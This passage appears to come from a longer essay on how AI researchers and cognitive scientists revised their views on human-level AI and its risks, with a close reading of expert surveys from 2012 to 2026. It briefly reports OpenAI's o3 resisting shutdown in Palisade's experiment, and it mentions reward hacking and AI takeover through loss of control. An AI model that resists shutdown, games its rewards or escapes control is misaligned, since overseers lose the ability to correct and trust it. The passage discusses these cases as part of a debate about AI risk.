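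Bengio now thinks he was also protecting himself. People want to believe their work does good, and it is painful to suspect that a career may have contributed to something destructive. He concluded that researchers tend to brush such thoughts aside or turn to reassuring arguments. This is a plausible account of his own behaviour, but it cannot show who is right, since people who warn of disaster may also enjoy feeling important. Bengio accepts that his thinking is probably still biased, and he criticises both confident predictions of doom and mockery of them.

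When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, and they seemed to confirm that it was weak at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2 thinking. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually did. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computation and data. He had spent more than two years on a method for giving networks this kind of reasoning, and it began to look as though the gap might soon close. He revised his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. The adjustment took him all winter and much of the spring, according to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*.

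In spring 2023, Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. He told the Associated Press that his main concern was that people would misuse the technology for disinformation and cyberattacks. He described himself as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic by temperament (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). He later read more research on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. By the time he addressed the TED conference in April 2025, he was also proposing a remedy: building systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). In October 2026, Alexander still counted him, with Hinton, among the people warning about AI.

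### Surprise, argument, dates and permission

All three men said the abilities of language models had surprised them, and they came to expect human-level AI much sooner. New arguments influenced them less. Bengio knew Russell's argument for about four years before he acted on it, which fits Selman's explanation of the earlier shift among AI researchers. Hinton's point about identical copies was newer to most people, but engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for years, and the idea became alarming when GPT-4 showed what such training could produce.

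Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, changed his mind little except about how soon the danger might come. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and ten years later he was still worried about reward hacking, because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. But in September 2026, when several pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction, he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In the November lectures he described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as high. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people who want to stop them can't (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

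Freedom to speak also played a part. Hinton told reporters that he had left Google to talk more openly. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out, was angry that he had not used his position there to speak up, especially after the company removed Timnit Gebru in 2020. She accused him of skipping over discrimination and abuse that were already happening "to worry about something farther off". Her complaint is about his priorities and his silence, and could be justified even if his fears are too. Bengio, the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant, described an internal obstacle instead.

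A respected colleague who speaks out may give others permission to do the same and may also change what they believe, and the two effects are hard to separate. Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge talk with explaining why human-level AI would lead automatically to something superhuman. Hofstadter told Kim he had seen an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. The three changes of mind were therefore not wholly independent, and they are weaker evidence than if three experts had reached the same conclusion separately.

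People who knew the technology just as well were not persuaded. Aidan Gomez had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and ran a company in which Hinton had invested. He called the warnings "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do, and thought they harmed practical work on policy.

### Marcus, Mitchell and LeCun

Gary Marcus signed the pause letter although he still had doubts about language models. This surprised people who assumed that only believers in AGI would be afraid of AI. Marcus argued that an unreliable system can do a great deal of damage without being very intelligent if millions of people depend on it. His position was less of a reversal than it looked, because he had already complained in 2018 that deep learning was unreliable.

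Melanie Mitchell did not sign. In June 2023 she and Yann LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Mitchell argued that the stories of extinction were speculation and drew attention away from real harms. About two thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. Under the rules the side that gained votes won, so Mitchell and LeCun won although most of the audience still disagreed with them. A swing of a few points among ticket buyers is very weak evidence of how strong the arguments were.

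By 2026 Mitchell had changed her tone more than her position. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that the speed of progress had surprised her in many ways and that some old worries about computers had come true. She meant Weizenbaum's fears that people would treat computers as if they were human, trust them too much and hand over control to them. She was frustrated that prominent people described AI systems as sentient, devious or scheming, and that politicians were making policy on that basis. She thought science fiction had primed everyone to take extreme scenarios too seriously.

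Mitchell is right that "scheming" suggests much more than an experiment can show. But the behaviour can be a problem whatever people call it. An engineer who needs to switch off a system that resists, as OpenAI's o3 did in Palisade's experiment, has the same difficulty whether or not the system has a mind. Mitchell's concern about people giving up control to machines also overlaps with safety researchers' concerns, although she thinks the cause will be misplaced trust and they mostly fear machines that resist.

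In March 2026 she also said that making sense of new situations requires something like a world model, a way of predicting how things will behave, and that language models did not yet have that capacity. Six months later GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that predicted how patrols would move in games it had never seen. The games were tiny worlds with simple rules, so this weakens her claim but does not refute it. In Quanta Magazine that August, before Astra's release, her main concern was that researchers lacked adequate ways to tell whether a model was reasoning or only producing text that looked like reasoning. She set out six principles for assessing machines better.

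LeCun has disagreed with Hinton and Bengio throughout. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that in May 2023 he said intelligent machines would bring "a new renaissance for humanity" and completely rejected the idea that they would dominate people just because they were smarter. He had defended the same view against Russell in 2019, arguing that designers can correct a machine's objectives.

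LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI because they lack world models. In a 2026 paper, he and his co-authors argue that human intelligence is not very general, and that AI should be specialised too. Mitchell agrees that individual people are good only at certain things, and thinks their generality comes more from living among other people than from any one mind. LeCun's doubts about language models are a reason to expect human-level AI to take longer, but his own company is trying to build the world models he says are missing. If it succeeds, his optimism will have to rest entirely on his argument about objectives.

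### People who study the mind, in 2026

Most of these converts and dissenters are computer scientists. Hofstadter is the most famous cognitive scientist to have changed his mind, and others have written more about what AI means for their field than about their own opinions. Sripada is a philosopher and psychiatrist who directs an institute for cognitive science at the University of Michigan. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (August 2026), he accused his colleagues of a comfortable inconsistency. He wrote that cognitive scientists are officially certain that the mind is a physical mechanism, but in practice have been almost completely bewildered by its most important abilities, and he calls this bewilderment mysterianism.

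One such ability is saying something appropriate to a new situation. Someone who sees a clown juggling iPhones will immediately have things to say about it, though no list of rules could have supplied them. Chomsky wrote that science was "as far today as Descartes was three centuries ago" from understanding this ability, and that it might never succeed. Jerry Fodor was equally pessimistic about general reasoning. He had helped to found the computational theory of mind, but he thought it worked only for specialised processes such as vision. In open-ended reasoning, anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else, and Fodor saw no way to divide such a process into parts that scientists could study. Dreyfus had found a similar difficulty in the sentence about the box in the pen.

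Language models now hold conversations and weigh evidence, so at least one kind of mechanism can do these things. Sripada accepts that building a machine is different from understanding it, and that people may work differently. But researchers can open up a model, damage parts of it, retrain it and compare it with others, which they could never do with a human brain. He expects models and people to share some principles. In the podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, Carroll (2026) introduces him as arguing, based on the methods cognitive scientists use to study people, that the models think more like humans than is generally supposed. In the same month, Mitchell, who also wants to use psychologists' methods, called AI an alien intelligence, so researchers have not yet settled the matter with these methods.

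Sripada also suspected that people would think less of themselves once they understood how their minds worked. Neuroskeptic had planned to answer that a thing can remain wonderful after it is explained. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the blogger deleted this argument as unnecessary, because a machine with no metaphysical mystery had just filled leading mathematicians with awe. Neuroskeptic now thinks the threat to people's self-image comes from competition, because they may no longer be the most intelligent beings in the universe. Hofstadter had felt both threats in 2023, when he told Kim that language models made the mind seem less mysterious and made him feel "extremely inferior".

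Sripada's hopes are probably unusual. In another post, *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that transformers are the best available computational model of language and reasoning, but quotes two researchers who observe that few neurobiologists treat them as a guide to how the brain computes. Neuroskeptic attributes this more to inattention than to considered rejection.

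Several critics maintained their positions in 2026, on points that better models do not affect. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She writes that it began as a label that would appeal to a funder and now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or transcribe speech. She is right about the label, but a single model can now do several of the jobs that she lists as separate technologies. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, defines AI as a relationship in which a device appears to do human mental work. Her definition includes the abacus. It also includes the alarm clock, which replaced people who were paid to wake workers by knocking on their windows. She judges a device by whether it harms people by displacing their thinking, benefits them by enhancing it, or merely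 replaces it. Test scores could not refute this view, because a more capable machine only lets people hand over more work.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is sceptical about AI consciousness, arguing in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of living things than of computation. Like Searle's argument, this is compatible with AGI defined by performance, so people who quote it against forecasts of AGI are misusing it.

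In November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams tried to describe what a defensible scepticism would now look like. He calls it responsible scepticism, and counts himself and Pinker among its adherents. Responsible sceptics doubt that AI will transform the world within a few years, partly because changes of that size have almost never happened so fast, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. But they don't call current systems stochastic parrots, deny abilities that the systems have, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall. They also don't assume that the human mind has some ingredient that no machine could copy.

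Williams admits this caution has a poor recent record on AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems achieved one in July 2025. He thinks none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and governments should take that possibility into account.

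Bengio had made a similar point in 2023 with a story about two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent, and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard's attitude suits a government deciding what to prepare for, even though Fermi's suits a scientist deciding what to believe. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is unlikely can therefore support many of the same precautions as Hinton, provided the chance is not negligible and the precautions are not too burdensome.

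## What surveys of researchers show, 2012 to 2026

Surveys are the best way to find out how many of Hinton and Bengio's colleagues agree with them. The best-known surveys cover people who build AI rather than people who study the mind. Most of those invited did not reply, and differences in wording have shifted forecasts by decades. Comparisons are most reliable when researchers ask similar people the same question in different years, and only a few surveys allow that.

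### Polls before and during 2013

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the 1956 summer project there. The audience included many prominent AI researchers and every surviving participant in the project. They voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) printed some of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Many AI researchers in 2006 therefore still held the strongest form of scepticism, at least about machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

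Worry about the consequences also dates back to at least the 1970s. The 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Bostrom and the philosopher Müller ran their own survey between November 2012 and the spring of 2013. They avoided the term AGI, which they thought would put some people off, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning one that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited about 550 people, and 170 replied. Those invited were participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence,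 and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

Half of all respondents gave such a machine an even chance of existing by 2040 or earlier. Attendees of the AGI conferences strongly influenced this figure, since they gave 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040, while the medians of the other groups were between 2048 and 2050. People who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that AGI is worth pursuing. They also had the highest response rate, at 65 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the most cited authors and 10 per cent for the Greek researchers. The most cited authors' median of 2050 is a better guide to what established AI researchers thought, though it is based on only 29 people.

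Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent, followed by artificial neural networks with 40, faster hardware with 37 and large datasets with 36. The systems that later came closest to the goal were neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware, but fewer than half of respondents had chosen each of these. About 18 per cent chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 4 per cent answered "never" when asked by what year there would be a 50 per cent chance of achieving it, so some respondents had probably given the questions little thought.

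### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni objected in 2016 to the use of such figures to support fears of superintelligence. He sent a single question to 193 fellows of the AAAI, an honour the association gives to distinguished researchers, and 80 answered. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought AI would reach it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

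Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that the poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", although he was one of the best-known people warning of the danger. Like Bostrom, he thought safety work should start early even if superintelligence was decades away.

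Etzioni's headline does not follow from his data, because the two surveys hardly disagree about dates. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, and a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, since 25 years from 2016 is 2041. Etzioni did find more people who said "never" than might have been expected, and his respondents were more distinguished than those from the AGI conferences.

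### Two questions about the same achievement

Katja Grace, a researcher in Berkeley, has led the largest series of surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and they repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all of the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in the previous two, according to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page published by her organisation, AI Impacts. This makes the series the best evidence of how opinion has changed.

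It also contains the clearest demonstration of how much wording matters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 survey, in which a computer assigned people at random to one of two questions:

- In what year will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- In what year will it be possible to build machines that carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

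The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later, even though similar people answered the two questions at the same time.

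The people asked about occupations had first estimated when machines would take over particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Or they may have pictured the jobs actually disappearing, which takes much longer than building a machine that could do them, even though the survey told them to ignore this. Whatever the reason, most respondents cannot have had a settled date in mind before they were asked. A journalist could quote 2047 from this survey to show that AI researchers expect human-level AI soon, or 2116 to show the opposite.

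Even the single date for each question depends on the analysts' choices. Each person gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must use judgement both to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. Suppose one person is sure that the machines will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2130. An analyst who averages their dates gets 2080, but one who averages their probabilities gets 50 per cent for every year from 2030 until 2130, and could report any date in that century as the halfway point. Real answers are less extreme, but researchers do disagree by many decades.

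### How far the expected date has moved

The headline medians from 2013 and 2023 are not directly comparable, because the surveys asked different people different questions. In 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would do most professions as well as a typical person, and the combined median was 2040. In 2023, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than any worker, which is much harder, and the combined median was 2047. The later date therefore doesn't show that AI researchers became more sceptical during the decade in which AI improved fastest.

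In Grace's series, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), although AlphaGo's victories and the release of GPT-3 came in between. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, 13 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also reports this drop. The date for every occupation moved from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then back to 2116 in 2023. AI Impacts summarised the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys as a fall of one to five decades, depending on the question.

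The timing suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the change. OpenAI released both between the 2022 survey, which closed in early August, and the 2023 survey, which took place in October. No argument of comparable importance appeared in those fourteen months, so the figures support Selman's view that AI researchers change their minds when they see machines do new things. They also suggest that most researchers changed their minds at about the same time as Hinton and Bengio, not because of them.

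The change could partly reflect who answered. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more and a journal. Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace invited in 2023 replied, down from 21 per cent in 2016. Her team offered payment and said little about the topic in the invitation, so that people with strong views would not be much more likely to take part. These precautions help, but the people who did not reply may still think differently. If half of those who replied held some opinion but only 30 per cent of the others did, the figure for all the researchers invited would be 33 per cent.

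In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its standing panel of experts. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of human experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median date was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean blog post on whether AGI forecasts can be scored. This is three years later than Grace's 2047, but the difference does not show that progress since 2023 made experts more doubtful, because the two groups answered different questions. The panel also answered before the autumn of 2026, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

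Lee contrasts the panel with the investor Nathan Benaich, who predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report* that October without defining the term, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether he was right.

Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress, and the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it even more. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to eighteen. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would make any cautious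 forecaster look bad, so this is limited evidence about dates decades away. But it does mean that a long median timeline in a survey is weak evidence that AGI is far off.

### Whether estimates of extinction risk have moved

Respondents to Grace's surveys also estimated how likely it was that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, which indicates that fewer people gave very high figures. Researchers' estimates of this risk did not rise during the year in which they brought their expected date forward by 13 years.

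Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question ten years earlier. On average, their respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent, but the average was 8 per cent among the most cited authors and 24 per cent among people from the AGI conferences. The 8 per cent is close to the mean of 9 per cent that Grace found among published AI researchers in 2023. Only 29 of the most cited authors responded, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but the two figures show no sign of a rise.

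A median of 5 per cent may not reflect a careful estimate, because people often write 5 per cent when they mean that something is unlikely but should not be ruled out, and they may keep giving that answer whatever happens. The median answers to two other questions in the 2023 survey give another reason for doubt, because they are inconsistent. The median was 5 per cent when researchers were asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but 10 per cent when they were asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways in which AI might cause that outcome. The second question may have drawn higher answers because it describes how the disaster would happen, and people tend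 to think an event is more likely when they can picture it.

The higher figure has had much more publicity. After the 2022 survey, campaigners often said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. They took this from the question about control, which only 162 people had answered. They also left out that the question covered disempowerment, a terrible outcome in which people would survive but permanently lose power over their lives.

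The same caution applies to the 2024 survey, which Grace's group published in September 2026. Alexander reports that it had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and that more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. That result supports his argument that the warnings are not a corporate plot, but it is poor evidence that fear had grown. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10 per cent was already between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, so "more than half" could be a real increase or almost no change.

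Alexander adds that current numbers would probably be higher. That is a reasonable guess, given what AI systems have done since 2024, but the earlier surveys are a reason to doubt it. Researchers had already seen GPT-4 by October 2023, and their median estimate of the risk had not changed.

Open questions give a very different impression. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that most are not. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, 3 per cent mentioned existential risk. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, which come from asking about extinction directly. Someone who thinks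 there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction can still be more worried about disinformation, which is already here. The UCL question measures what comes to mind first, but the blog post's title treats the researchers who mentioned existential risk as the only ones who worry about it.

Experts think milder disasters are much more likely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate as 62 per cent and the median superforecaster's as 70 per cent. A single crash caused by faulty software could meet that standard, so the estimates are almost no guide to the risk of extinction.

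### Doubts about language models and scaling

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with language, about some of the disputes described earlier. They ran the survey in early summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. About two thirds of the 480 respondents belonged to the main target group, people who had recently published in the field's main venues, and they made up about 5 per cent of that group.

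One statement was that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Bender and Koller had denied this two years earlier with the story of the octopus. Respondents divided almost equally, with 51 per cent agreeing. The term "non-trivial" is vague, so two people with the same view of how the models work could have given different answers because they disagreed about what counts as understanding.

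The survey also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer. They thought that about 47 per cent would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues valued linguistic theory and work from other disciplines. So in 2022 many sceptics of scaling underestimated how many colleagues shared their view. Enthusiasts for scaling were prominent, and respondents probably judged the field by the people they heard most. Now that warnings from famous researchers get so much attention, people could similarly overestimate how many researchers share those concerns.

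Improve the News' *Survey* reported another of the survey's results under the headline that 36 per cent of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level AI catastrophe. The 36 per cent had agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause such a catastrophe this century. Many people who find an outcome plausible do not expect it, and the statement did not require the AI to escape human control.

Doubts about scaling were still common three years later. In March 2025 the AAAI published a report by a new presidential panel, which had surveyed 475 people. About 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, though critics of the AI industry have quoted the result as proof that experts do not believe in AGI at all. LeCun, who runs a company trying another route, could have agreed with the majority. The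 result is also hard to check against later developments, because developers have both used far more computation than in early 2025 and changed how they train models, and respondents might disagree about whether the new methods still count as a current approach.

In a smaller survey from 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how much they knew about the arguments for concern. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's example of the coffee robot. Those who were least worried also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Intelligibberish suggests that most researchers may be calm because they have not studied the question. Field's results fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. And 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should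 be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of those who agreed had never heard of one of the main arguments for that concern.

### What researchers want done

Researchers' support for work on safety has risen more clearly than their estimates of the danger. In 2016, 49 per cent of Grace's respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This rose to 69 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and, according to Alexander, 72 per cent in 2024. Almost all of the increase came before ChatGPT, in the years when safety research became an ordinary part of machine learning. Support has probably grown more than these figures show, because respondents were judging whether safety research should have a higher priority than it had at the time, and the field was much bigger in 2024 than in 2016. But the surveys defined safety research broadly, so a person who wanted more work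 on reliability or bias could agree without thinking of extinction.

Researchers were more divided about the pace of development. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress than at present, 38 per cent chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. When the UCL team asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, about four in ten AI researchers disagreed and 29 per cent agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In the AAAI survey, about 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control AGI fully.

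Opinion seems to have shifted by the autumn of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems. The survey followed Coxon's resignation and a run of extraordinary results. The figure is well above the 35 per cent of 2023, but the two questions differ, since a person may welcome faster progress in AI generally and still want the few leading companies to slow down. It also doesn't conflict with the AAAI's 70 per cent, because someone who wants slower frontier development can still oppose a complete halt.

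The table sets out the main surveys of AI researchers in the order in which they took place.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups (31% of those invited) | Year with a 50% chance of machines that can do most professions | 2040; 2050 among the most cited authors |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows (41%) | When superintelligence will arrive | 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 25% never |
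| Grace, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences (21%) | Year with a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 480 language researchers (about 5% of the main target group) | Whether a model trained only on text could understand language | 51% agreed |
| Grace, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences (17%) | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
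| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15%) | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |
| Grace, 2024 | 1,580 conference authors | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | More than half said at least 10% |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 people | Whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether they had heard of instrumental convergence | 21% had |
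| Survey described by Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop frontier development | More than half in favour |

### People who study the mind

None of the surveys in the table sampled psychologists, linguists or neuroscientists as a group. The closest is Müller and Bostrom's sample of participants in the 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, many were critical of large claims about AI, and Hubert Dreyfus was a main speaker at the conference. If the disagreement over AGI were only between people who build machines and people who study minds, this group should have given much later dates than the engineers.

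Respondents from a conference on the theory of AI gave a median year of 2048 for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, against 2050 for both the most cited AI authors and the Greek researchers. On average they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent, more than twice the figure for the most cited authors. However, only 43 of the 88 people asked replied, and the averages left out anyone who answered "never". Such a conference also attracts people who already find the subject important, and few experimental psychologists would have been there.

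Two surveys asked philosophers and consciousness researchers about machine consciousness, but neither asked whether a machine could match people at every cognitive task. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers which kinds of being include some that are conscious. About 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards including the AI systems of the time, and 39 per cent did so for future ones. Jolien Francken and colleagues (2022) put a similar question to 166 people who study consciousness, many of them psychologists and neuroscientists, and about two thirds said that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. Anil Seth's doubts about conscious machines were a minority view in that small sample.
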